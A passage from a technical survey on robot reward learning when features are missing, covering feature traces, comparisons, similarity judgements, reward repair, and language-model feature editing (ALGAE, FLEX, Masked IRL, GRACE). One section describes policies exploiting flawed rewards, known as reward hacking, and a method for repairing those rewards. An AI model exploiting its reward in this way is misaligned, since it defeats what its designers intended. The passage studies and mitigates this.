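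Bobu and colleagues tested this version with rewards that depended equally on one, two or three features. These were the largest amounts of data they gave each method:

| Features in the true reward | Offline method | Deep inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 10 traces and 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations |
| Table and laptop | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations |
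| Table, laptop and person | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations |

Demonstrations averaged 64 states in these tasks, so for three features the offline method used about 1,100 states and the rival about 1,900.

With expert teachers, the offline method again learned more accurate rewards overall (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < 0.0001). The deep network matched it when only the height above the table mattered, as expected for such a simple reward. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because over all three tasks, trajectories planned with the offline method's rewards did not score significantly better under the true reward than the deep network's. After seeing this result, Bobu and colleagues repeated the test without the one-feature task, and only then found a significant difference.

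With features taught by the 12 inexperienced participants, the offline method had no significant advantage over the rival method, even though experts provided the demonstrations for the weights. The same features had been good enough in the online tests, where each reward combined one taught feature with accurate ones. In the offline tests, a reward could consist of three inaccurate features, and no choice of weights can correct a feature that has the wrong shape. The rival method also had the advantage of expert demonstrations on a real arm, so the inexperienced participants' traces might have worked better if they had been collected on a real arm too. Bobu and colleagues expected this but did not test it.

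Bobu and colleagues also fitted linear rewards using one to ten random features, which were the outputs of untrained networks. These rewards were consistently worse than the deep network's. Efficient learning therefore requires the right features, not just a linear reward with few weights. In a survey of robot representations, Bobu also says that the structure a feature list adds is useful only if it is correct.

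### Correlated inputs

The problem that traces are meant to solve can recur in the new feature. When a person moves the gripper away from the laptop, the elbow and wrist move too. A network that receives the positions of all the joints can order the states correctly using the elbow's position, then give wrong values when the arm reaches the same place in a different posture.

Bobu and colleagues could describe the state with as many as 97 numbers, including joint angles, positions and the orientation of every joint. With so few traces, networks trained on all 97 often relied on accidental correlations. They reduced the input to 36 numbers: 27 for the positions of the joints and objects, and nine for the gripper's orientation. Even then, training on positions and orientation together made the features for the person and for the laptop in a new place much worse. In the main experiments, they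 therefore gave each network only the positions or only the orientation, depending on the feature.

This choice requires someone to know which kind of input matters. Bobu and colleagues tried to automate it. They briefly trained one network on each group of inputs, using half of the traces, and kept the group whose network better predicted the other half. This method selected the right group about 85% of the time. On average it repaired the two damaged features, but it made the results more variable, because a wrong choice left the network without the information it needed.

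Even the 27 positions contained too many correlated numbers for the most complex feature. When the network for two objects received only the nine coordinates of the gripper and the objects, it learned the finer structure it had missed.

The robot could also ask the person which inputs matter. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) tested this for nine relations between objects, such as "near" and "upright". The robot learned from labelled examples instead of traces. It first asked up to three simple questions, such as whether the sizes of the objects mattered, and removed the inputs that the answers ruled out. This sped up learning for all nine relations, although the answers came from a simulated person who always answered correctly.

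Removing inputs does not help if the traces themselves are ambiguous, as in the test with a cup beside the laptop in Ngui and colleagues' study of environment edits. They also tested a preference for the robot to avoid the laptop only when the cup it is carrying is open. The original method learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input contains the positions of objects but not their properties. Ngui and colleagues added these properties to the input and introduced a second kind of trace, in which all the states should have the same value. With a closed cup, they moved the arm around the laptop to show that the arm's position made no difference. Two of their models, which represent the scene as a network of related objects, then had almost no error for the closed cup.

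### Where the object positions come from

The experiments with traces gave the robot the exact positions of the laptop and the other objects. In a home, the robot would have to estimate these positions from camera images, where objects may hide one another. Training the feature directly on images or on *point clouds* (sets of measured surface points) would require far more examples than a person can give.

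Bobu and colleagues addressed this with a simulator, which provides the exact position of every object. The robot first learns a relation from human labels on these positions, then uses the result to label 80,000 simulated scenes. It trains a second network on the point clouds of those scenes, without further human input. After 500 human labels, this network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most of the nine relations. Networks trained directly on the human-labelled point clouds did no better than chance on six of the nine.

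An expert can give 500 yes-or-no labels in about ten minutes. The labels in these tests were simulated, and random errors in a few per cent of them did little harm, but real people may make more systematic errors. Any mistakes in the first network carry over to the second. The researchers used the learned relations to place objects with a real robot arm and camera, and the system sometimes failed when one object hid much of another.

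### What the person has to know and do

Feature traces require the person to recognise what is missing and to move the robot in a way that steadily reduces it. This is easy for distance from a laptop but harder for something as abstract as comfort, which a person may feel without knowing which movement would reduce it. Bobu and colleagues add that constraints are awkward to teach, since a feature that jumps from forbidden to allowed has no gradual decline to show. Their features also depend on a single state that contains no velocities, so a person could not use these traces to teach the robot to slow down near a vase.

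Giving the traces can also be risky, because the person has to start each one in a state the robot should avoid, such as directly in front of someone's face. Ngui and colleagues developed their headset system partly because a virtual arm can start from a dangerous position without hurting anyone or breaking anything. With a real arm, using an empty cup would remove the danger to the laptop, but not the danger of moving the arm close to a face.

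Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could reduce the teaching effort by choosing where the traces should start. It would train several networks on the traces so far and ask for the next trace where the networks disagree most. They also suggest two ways to catch a badly taught feature before the robot uses it. The robot could recalculate β̂ with the new feature included, since a feature that matches what the person meant should make their input easier to explain. Or it could show the person the learned feature, or the behaviour it leads to, and let them reject it. They tested none of these proposals, and recalculating β̂ could miss a wrong feature that varies with the right one.

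## Learning missing features from comparisons, similarity judgements and demonstrations

Other methods require less human effort than feature traces because they reuse demonstrations the robot already has or use questions that a person can answer in a few seconds.

| Input | What the person does | What the robot learns | Amount used with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | performs the task | logical combinations of supplied components | 500 trips by ten taxis |
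| Comparisons with a reason | picks one of two trajectories and names the feature that decided it | weights of known features | 20 questions per person |
| Feature-level preferences | picks one of two options, picks again for each feature, and describes what mattered | weights of known features | 30 questions per person |
| Comparisons alone | picks one of two trajectories | one new feature without a name | 100 questions per person |
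| Similarity judgements | picks the two most similar of three trajectories | several new features without names | 100 questions for each of ten people |
| Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together | shows, pushes and chooses | a whole reward from the raw state | six inputs per person |
| Comparisons with a reference behaviour | picks between the robot's behaviour and the reference | a correction to an existing reward | none (simulated answers only) |

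Reasons and feature-level preferences speed up learning, but neither adds a feature to the list.

### Building features from demonstrations

Early work started with many simple components and used an algorithm to find useful combinations. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) combines them into logical conjunctions, which are true only when all their components are true. The paper compares this method with MMPBoost, which builds features by boosting, a technique that adds simple predictors one at a time to reduce the remaining error.

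Conjunctions can express preferences that a weighted sum of their components cannot. Suppose a person minds the cup being near the laptop only when the cup is open. One component is 1 when the cup is near, and another is 1 when it is open. Neither a closed cup near the laptop nor an open cup far away should be penalized, so both weights must be zero, and the sum cannot penalize an open cup near the laptop. A single negative weight on the conjunction "near and open" penalizes only that case.

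Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the conjunctions as unknowns, to infer along with their weights. A designer supplies M yes-or-no components, and each feature can use a component as it is, negate it or leave it out. That allows up to 3^M features. One of their tests had 31 components and therefore about 600 trillion possible features, far too many to check one by one. The algorithm instead starts with some set of features and weights and repeats four steps:

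1. For each component, it chooses whether any feature may use it.
2. For each component in each feature, it chooses whether to negate it.
3. It chooses which components each feature includes, and sometimes proposes an entirely new feature.
4. It proposes a small random change to each weight.

The algorithm judges each change by planning with the changed reward and calculating how probable the demonstrated actions are under a Boltzmann model. It tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable. A prior called the Indian buffet process favours a small number of features without fixing that number in advance. After many repetitions, the algorithm averages the sampled rewards, or returns the most probable set of features for someone to read.

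In one test, an agent moved around a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of two particular colours, −2 near the first colour but not the second, and 0 elsewhere. In the example Choi and Kim show, their method captured both rules with four features, whereas Levine and colleagues' method produced 21 features. However, two of the four features also depended on a third colour that had no effect on the true reward. With so many possible conjunctions, some will fit the demonstrations by chance.

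Choi and Kim also predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers from components such as road type, speed limit and turn angle. Their method correctly predicted 48.7% of the route distance, compared with 46.9% for a similar Bayesian method that weighted each component separately. The gain is small, but the features make sense to a reader. One penalises turning on a highway unless the turn is a soft right, which is how a driver takes an exit ramp.

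These methods still need a base set of components, and Choi and Kim assume that it includes everything that might affect the reward. If no component depends on the person's position, conjunctions cannot distinguish a path in front of their face from one behind their back. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011) replaced the conjunctions with a more general nonlinear function, but its inputs are still the supplied features.

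### Asking for the reason behind a choice

A comparison shows which path a person prefers but not why. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* therefore adds a second question: which feature was most responsible for the choice? It models the answer as

P(f | θ) = exp(β′ θ_f |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|) / Σᵢ exp(β′ θᵢ |Φᵢ(A) − Φᵢ(B)|),

where β′ measures how reliably the person names the right feature. (The formula suits features of which more is better.) Suppose two paths differ by 1 unit in distance from the laptop, which has a weight of 0.8, and by 0.5 units in distance from the person, which has a weight of 0.6. The two features contribute 0.8 and 0.3 to the difference in reward. With β′ = 2.5, the person names the laptop with a probability of 78%.

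In a pilot study, people also compared paths more consistently when the robot asked for reasons, and the estimated β for their comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. This may be partly because the robot then chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and such pairs are easier to judge. Ten people later answered 20 questions of each kind about how a simulated car should drive. In new scenes, they preferred the behaviour learned with reasons 74% of the time.

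The person can only name features that the robot already has. If distance from the face is not one of them, someone who chose a path because it stays clear of their face has to give a wrong reason or skip the question. Frequent skips could be a sign of a missing feature, especially if the two paths differ clearly in a known feature, but the study did not test this.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people for more than an overall choice. In their main task, people compare pairs of mushrooms that vary in six features, such as colour and smell. For each pair, they pick the mushroom they prefer, pick which they prefer on each feature, and describe which features decided their choice of mushroom. The learner minimises an equally weighted sum of the loss on the mushroom choices and the loss on the feature choices.

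The learner also infers that any feature the description leaves out made no difference to the choice. If someone mentions only colour and smell, swapping the two mushrooms' values for any of the other four features should not change the choice. There are 16 ways to swap some, all or none of those four, so one answer can become 16 training pairs.

In a linear reward, the swapped pairs push the weights of unmentioned features towards zero. Let the two options differ by d₁ in a mentioned feature and by d₂ in an unmentioned one. The original pair and the swapped pair together add

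−log σ(θ₁d₁ + θ₂d₂) − log σ(θ₁d₁ − θ₂d₂)

to the loss. This sum has the same value for θ₂ and −θ₂, and it is convex (bowl-shaped), so for any θ₁ it is lowest when θ₂ is zero.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 online participants, 12 for each type of question. The full method learned more accurate rewards than comparisons alone from the same number of pairs, particularly when few of the six features mattered. Participants who compared every feature took significantly longer than those who only picked a mushroom (p = 0.03). Those who also described their reasons did not take significantly longer (p = 0.41). This is surprising because they had more to do, and the small groups may explain it.

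The researchers gave participants the reward functions to follow, so they knew exactly which features mattered. At home, a person may leave out a feature because they forgot it or because the two options hardly differed in it. The learner would then wrongly infer that the person doesn't care about that feature, and each swapped pair would repeat the error.

In a second task, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4 match descriptions that people had written about flights to a list of eight features. The method again learned faster with these descriptions than from comparisons alone. But if a description mentions something that isn't on the list, the matching step can't add it.

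### Learning an unnamed feature from comparisons

A missing feature leaves a pattern in the robot's prediction errors, even if nobody names the feature. In the earlier example of omitted-variable bias, the robot underestimated how often the person would choose path A when the path was also farther from their body, and overestimated how often they would choose it when the path was closer. These errors depend on where the person is sitting, so a neural network given the person's position could learn to predict them.

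Katz and colleagues add a network of this kind to a list of hand-written features:

R(τ) = θᵀΦ(τ) + w Φ_new(τ).

They train the network, its weight w and the old weights θ on the same comparisons. In their study, 15 licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about how a car should drive near another car, and then 75 more as a test. The new feature improved the test predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. The new feature also made the planned trajectories, which had been nearly identical for almost all the drivers, vary more from driver to driver.

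Katz and colleagues then plotted the network's output for one driver. It was high when the car drove straight, stayed on the road, kept its distance from the other car and travelled just to the left of it. Heading and collision avoidance were already in the feature list. The network had therefore learned a mix of something new and parts of the old features, so its weight and the old features' weights have to be interpreted together.

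The network's inputs also limited what it could learn, because they included the distance between the two cars but not which one was ahead. When Katz and colleagues added an input that made it possible to tell, the network learned that the driver preferred to be in front. Another weakness is that the robot chose which training pairs to ask about using only the hand-written features. A missing feature might hardly have varied between the two options in a pair, in which case the answers would contain little information about it.

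### Asking which behaviours are alike

Comparisons reveal only what matters for the current task. Someone in a hurry for coffee may ignore the laptop in every comparison today but care about it tomorrow. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses similarity judgements, in which the robot shows three trajectories and the person picks the two most alike. The person can judge two paths alike if both keep the cup low and away from the laptop, even if one passes on the left and the other on the right.

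A neural network turns each trajectory into a short vector Φ(τ), and training places similar trajectories close together. Let d(τ₁, τ₂) = ‖Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)‖² be the squared distance between two trajectories. If the person picks τ₁ and τ₂ as the similar pair, the loss is

max(0, d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₁, τ₃) + m) + max(0, d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₂, τ₃) + m),

where m is a safety margin. Suppose m is 1, the similar pair are 3 apart, and τ₃ is 2 from τ₁ and 5 from τ₂. The first term is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2, and the second is 0 because τ₃ is already far enough from τ₂. Training then moves τ₁ closer to τ₂ and away from τ₃. Afterwards, the robot keeps the network fixed and learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons, with Φ(τ) as the input.

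Bobu and colleagues first used a simulated arm whose trajectories consisted of 2,037 raw numbers, and simulated people who cared about four features. Vectors learned from 1,000 similarity questions predicted these features better than vectors from networks trained on 1,000 comparisons or without any human input. They also led to more accurate rewards for 20 new sets of preferences. With only 100 questions, the version that did best with more questions was no better than guessing. Networks trained on comparisons often did worse than untrained ones, perhaps because they learned correlations that held only for the preferences in the training data.

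Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about paths that differed in height above the table and distance from the laptop. The network trained on their answers predicted both features about twice as well as an untrained network, and it improved predictions of their preferences (p = 0.025). It also improved preference predictions for people whose similarity answers the researchers had left out of training (p = 0.043), so a group of users could share the teaching.

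The effect was much smaller than in simulation, and an untrained network is a weak baseline. The researchers had also told the participants which two features to consider, so the study does not show that similarity questions can uncover a feature nobody has thought of. Some participants found it hard to decide which paths were alike when one feature matched and the other did not.

The method also doesn't produce a readable list of features. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every distance between them unchanged, so the loss is the same whether or not the network uses separate numbers for the laptop and the table. Bobu and colleagues suspect that their network mixed the two.

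### Learning the reward without a list

Mehta and Losey argue in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a robot should not depend on a feature list, because it will inevitably face tasks that its designer did not expect. Their robot trains a neural network to score raw states and turns every input into comparisons. For a demonstration, the robot makes smooth random changes to the path, and the network learns to score the original above the altered versions. For a correction, the network also learns to score the corrected segment above the robot's own. The robot trains three such networks, asks the person about pairs of paths on which the networks disagree, and plans with the networks' average score.

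In one test, Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people whose rewards depended on three features. Each person gave a demonstration and answered ten comparisons. A Bayesian method given all three features did better than a neural network. When one feature was removed, the Bayesian method got worse with each additional comparison because it fit the answers using only the two remaining features, and it ended up with higher regret than the neural network.

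They also compared their network with *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the method based on feature traces. Simulated people taught a real arm three tasks, each with one feature for the goal and another for how to move there. When the robot knew both features, the neural network did equally well in one task and worse in the other two. When the second feature was missing, the neural network had lower regret in all three tasks, although the other method had received ten additional traces.

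This result appears to conflict with the earlier finding that feature traces led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning, but the neural networks in the two comparisons learned differently. Mehta and Losey's network also used corrections and had many generated alternatives for each input. In both comparisons, the developers of the winning method ran the test. Both results show that a complete list of features is an advantage, but they don't show which method better repairs an incomplete list.

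The generated alternatives are useful only if the person's path is better than the paths near it. Mehta and Losey give the example of someone who cannot reach the far side of the table. All of that person's demonstrations stop short, so the network would learn to reward stopping there. Mehta and Losey suggest using comparisons to detect such biases.

Without a list of features, the reward is much harder to check, because a neural network has no separate weight for the distance to the laptop that an engineer could read. The robot also can't tell the person that it is uncertain about that distance, or scale down an update to that weight alone. It can show two paths on which its networks disagree, but the person has to work out how the paths differ. Mehta and Losey say they cannot guarantee safe behaviour unless the designer imposes limits, for example on the arm's speed.

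Even this method depends on a list of sorts, because someone decides what the raw state contains.

### Keeping the old reward and learning a correction

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the reward that a designer wrote and add a learned correction g:

r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_old(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

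where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The correction is a neural network, and its output is zero at the start. In each round, the learner trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares trajectories from this policy with trajectories from a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic, and the learner refits g to all the answers so far.

Different corrections can explain the same answer. Suppose the old reward gives 5 points to a path that passes the person's face and 3 points to a reference path that stays clear of it, but the person prefers the reference path. The learner could add 3 points to the reference path or subtract 3 from the other one. To settle the matter, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the usual loss for comparisons:

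- If the old reward ranked a pair correctly, the loss penalises any correction to either trajectory.
- If it ranked the pair wrongly, the loss penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory only.

The learner therefore subtracts points from the path past the face. Subtracting points is suitable when the old reward omits something harmful, because that reward is too high wherever the harm occurs. Both penalties weaken over time, so the learner can still add points where the old reward was too low.

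In one of the four test tasks, a reward for setting pandemic restrictions is missing a feature of this kind, the political cost of lockdowns. A policy trained on that reward keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected. The other tasks involve insulin doses, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In all four, the method eventually did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the old reward, and it usually needed far fewer comparisons. *Residual reward modelling*, a concurrent method, also learns an additive correction, but without the two penalties or the reference policy. It often failed to find a good correction even after many comparisons.

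The answers came from simulated people who followed the true reward, and each result is an average of only three training runs. In the insulin task, much longer training on the repaired reward made the policy worse, which suggests the repaired reward still contained errors the policy could exploit.

The repaired reward has almost the same form as the one Katz and colleagues use, which also adds a neural network to hand-written features. But Katz and colleagues retrain the old weights, while Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the old reward unchanged. Leaving it unchanged is sensible if a designer chose it carefully. If a robot learned it while a feature was missing, the old weights may already be wrong, and the correction has to cancel them. In the laptop example, the old weight on distance from the laptop would stay at 0.99 even though the person does not care about the laptop. The network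 would have to contribute −0.99 for distance from the laptop and 2 for distance from the person. An engineer who read only the old reward would wrongly conclude that the person cares about the laptop.

The correction could still help an engineer find the missing feature. If the largest corrections all occur when the cup is near someone's face, the engineer could write a feature for the distance between the cup and the face, then refit the weights. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this use of g.

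## Proposing and editing features with language models

Language models can do much of an engineer's work in finding and writing a missing feature. Their training text covers coffee, laptops and household habits in great detail, so a model can often guess from one example what a person objects to. It can then write a short program that measures it. The robot fits the weights as usual, and nobody has to guide the arm through ten feature traces.

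### Adding one feature at a time

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, developed a method of this kind called ALGAE. It starts with an incomplete list of features and a few demonstrations, and repeats five steps:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward.
2. It gives a language model this path, the person's demonstration, a description of the task and scene, and the names of the known features. It asks for the one new feature that best explains what the demonstration did better.
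3. The language model writes code that computes this feature from the robot's state.
4. The robot adds the feature to its list and refits all the weights to the demonstrations with the maximum-entropy method.
5. It plans again. If the new path is close enough to the demonstration, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Suppose the robot's only feature is the distance to its goal, and it carries the cup straight over the laptop, while the person's demonstration goes around it. The demonstration also passes farther from the person sitting beside the laptop, and its path is more curved. The two paths alone don't show which of these differences matters. The language model chooses the most likely explanation, which for a cup of coffee is probably avoiding the laptop. ALGAE therefore uses common sense to choose between correlated features, whereas earlier methods needed more demonstrations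 in varied layouts.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE with GPT-4o on 5-by-5 grid worlds and on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee. The robot lacked one relevant feature at the start. After learning, it had to reach new goals or cope with objects in new places. They scored its paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. These are the scores for new goals:

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Model lists all features at once | Model also sets the weights | Random path |
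|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Water (grid) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Laptop (arm) | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Table (arm) | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Cup angle (arm) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Person (arm) | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

A learner that used the raw state without any features scored about the same as a random path. The language model did worse when it listed all the features at once, because it tended to include many irrelevant ones. But ALGAE had no advantage for distance to the person, with new goals or with objects in new places. Each score averages only three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.12 for ALGAE on the arm, so the smaller differences there are uncertain.

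When two features were missing, ALGAE's score rose with each round. ALGAE also did better than a language model alone on a legged robot with an arm, whose tasks included watering a plant from the demonstrated height. The gap was wider than in simulation because, in a cluttered room, the language model alone wrote features for every object in sight.

However, the stopping test in these experiments compared the two paths on the true features, including the missing one, which a robot in a home can't do. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could judge the new path instead. Another option is to recalculate β, as Bobu and colleagues propose for features taught by traces.

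*ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) uses a check that needs no true features. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, drafts a set of features from pictures of the demonstration and the simulator's code. Inverse reinforcement learning then fits the weights. The robot compares its totals on the drafted features with the demonstrated totals, and the vision-language model revises the features based on the differences. On nine simulated robot tasks, the method performed on average 42.3% better than EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward from a text description. Removing the revision step worsened the method's results on all nine tasks.

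But this check covers only the features in the draft, so the robot could match every total and still carry the cup past someone's face. A gap is a reason to revise the features, but matching totals don't show that the list is complete.

### Adding, generalizing and masking

ALGAE can only add features. If the robot has a feature for the laptop and the person minds coffee near any electronic device, ALGAE might add a feature for the phone, then one for the tablet. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents FLEX, a method that can also widen or remove a feature.

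With FLEX, the person watches the robot's planned path and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The correction determines which features the robot uses, and demonstrations determine their weights. A language model applies three operations in a fixed order:

- **ADD** starts with a sufficiency check, in which the model decides whether the current features already capture what the correction is about. If they do, it adds nothing. If they don't, it names one new feature, and a second query produces the code.
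- **GENERALIZE** first asks the model for the intent behind the correction, such as protecting electronics from liquid. The model then decides for each feature whether this intent applies. If so, it replaces the feature with a broader one, based on a property in the robot's description of the scene. "Distance to laptop" can become "distance to electronic objects". The number of features stays the same.
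- **MASK** asks about each feature separately, and removes those the model judges irrelevant. Asking for all the decisions at once gave less consistent results.

The order matters because a newly added feature may itself be too narrow, and the model should judge relevance only once each feature is final.

GENERALIZE builds on *GIFT*, an earlier paper by Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026). Their method leaves the learned reward unchanged and matches each new object to a familiar one based on intent. If the intent is to pack art supplies, modelling clay is treated as a paintbrush, but a toothbrush is not. In four simulated tasks, this matching predicted people's preferred paths better than matching objects by appearance or name. Amin and colleagues warn that the language model may state the intent at an unpredictable level of abstraction. For example, "keep liquids away from electronics" and "keep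 liquids away from valuables" both cover a laptop, but only the second covers a painting.

### When adding is not enough

The first test of FLEX used seven situations in a 9-by-9 grid world, each needing a different combination of edits. In the kitchen version, the correction was always "Don't burn yourself on the stove." The scene could include a kettle, which is also hot, and a fridge, which doesn't matter. A second version used lava, a swamp and a meadow. The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list of features and only masks them, and with a single query asking the language model for a complete new list. All four used GPT-4o.

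| Edits needed | Features at the start (kitchen) | ALGAE | Masking only | Single query | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | goal | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | goal, stove | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | goal, stove, fridge | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | goal, fridge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | goal, fridge | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
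| Generalize and mask | goal, stove, fridge | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | goal, fridge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Adding features alone scores 1.00 when a feature is absent, but only 0.59 when a feature is too narrow. In the second case, the robot has a feature for the stove but needs one that covers both the stove and the kettle. The single query could in principle make every edit, but its results were erratic, and it did worst on the simplest problem.

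Three of the situations start with the same features and the same correction but need different edits. "The stove" could mean only the stove or anything hot, depending on the person. FLEX scored at least 0.99 in all three, so either the scene description hinted clearly enough at the right edit or a wrong guess barely lowered the score.

In a separate test, the researchers ran each operation by itself 105 times and counted how often its output differed from the expected edit. The error rates were 8.6% for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK. If the errors were independent, all three operations would be correct for 83% of single corrections and 39% of sequences of five corrections. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors hardly affect behaviour, at least in simple scenes.

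### Five corrections in a row

The researchers then tested longer use on a simulated Franka arm. In the coffee task, the sequence went as follows:

1. Only a bowl is on the table. The person wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so the robot adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill on it. The robot adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop, so one feature pulls the cup in and the other pushes it away. The person says to ignore the bowl, and the robot masks that feature.
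4. A phone overlaps the laptop. The robot avoids both, though it has no feature for phones, and the person is satisfied.
5. Someone removes the laptop, and the robot no longer avoids the phone. After another correction, it generalizes the laptop feature to all electronics.

At the fourth stage, the laptop feature substitutes for the missing phone feature, and the person's approval gives the robot no evidence that its feature list is incomplete.

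On average across this sequence and two similar ones involving a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and kept its high score. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated. The researchers designed the sequences to require all three operations, so FLEX's advantage could be smaller in ordinary use.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for five stages with each of three methods: FLEX, ALGAE and masking only. They rated FLEX higher than ALGAE on task performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). They also rated FLEX significantly higher than masking only on understanding their intent (p = 0.031), but not on avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.074) or task performance. Participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically.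 The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again reached a high reward by the end of the sequence.

The researchers set the preference in advance, and participants could replay the desired path next to the robot's current one. The study is therefore good evidence that the method can handle people's own wording, but it doesn't show how well people can describe their own preferences without a target path to look at.

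### Why long lists cause trouble

Redundant features can cause errors even when each is correct. Suppose a robot has one feature for closeness to the laptop and another for closeness to any electronic device. While the laptop is the only device on the table, the two features always have equal totals, so demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights. If the sum should be −1, gradient fitting that starts with both weights at zero gives each a weight of −0.5. When a phone replaces the laptop, only the second feature applies, and the robot penalises closeness to the phone half as much as it should.

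Pruning can remove a feature that still matters. Someone who types a correction about the laptop may also want the cup kept upright but not mention it because the robot is already doing so. If MASK removes the feature for the cup's angle, the next path may spill the coffee. Milli and colleagues' finding that extra features are safer than missing ones suggests keeping a feature when its relevance is in doubt. Merker and colleagues' relevance filter drops the feature in that case, but the filter only determines what to ask about.

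### Using an instruction to mask the raw state

*Masked IRL* applies the idea of masking to a neural network that has no list of features. The network receives 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, laptop and person, together with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". For each pair of demonstration and instruction, GPT-4o produces a mask m, where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant to the instruction and 0 if it is not. Training adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy loss:

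L_mask = Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

When the instruction is only about the laptop, a random shift in the person's position that changes the reward by 0.3 raises the loss by 0.3. The network therefore learns to ignore the person's position when it receives this instruction.

A simpler option is to set the irrelevant numbers to zero, but then a mistake in the mask removes useful information completely. Zeroing the inputs worked well with perfect masks but badly with masks from GPT-4o. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. In simulation, a network without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

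The researchers also measured the quality of the masks, including for vague instructions such as "Stay away":

| Instruction | Kept inputs that were relevant | Relevant inputs that the mask kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

GPT-5 clarifies an instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, much as ALGAE compares two paths. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. The clarified masks kept fewer irrelevant inputs but lost slightly more of the relevant ones. The researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarifications, so the resulting rewards are probably somewhat better than those from a typical round.

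On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, masks from the language model reduced regret by 44.8% compared with no masks. Perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%, so improving the language model's masks would evidently help.

### Searching for whole reward programs

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, do away with the division between features and weights. A language model writes the entire reward as a Python program, and an evolutionary search improves it. The search scores each program r by how well it separates states reached by an expert from other states:

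f(r) = E_expert[log D(s)] + E_other[log(1 − D(s))], with D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)).

D(s) is the estimated probability that state s came from the expert, and π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy chooses action a in state s. In each round, the search picks programs with probability proportional to exp(f). For each one, the language model is given the code and some states that the program scored badly, and it writes a revised version. The search then keeps the best programs. It can also train an agent on the best program and use the agent's behaviour as new negative examples.

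Sapora and colleagues tested this on 20 tasks in a grid world with written instructions. With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs separated expert states from other states perfectly, even on data held out from the search. Agents trained on the programs often did as well as agents trained on the true reward. When the task was to open two doors, for example, both kinds of agent succeeded every time, while a neural-network method given 2,000 expert trajectories succeeded 37% of the time. When the task was to find the door that matched a key, agents trained on the programs succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. In a simulated humanoid walking task, neural-network methods with 200 trajectories did better than the programs, perhaps because the language model had trouble reasoning about long lists of numbers.

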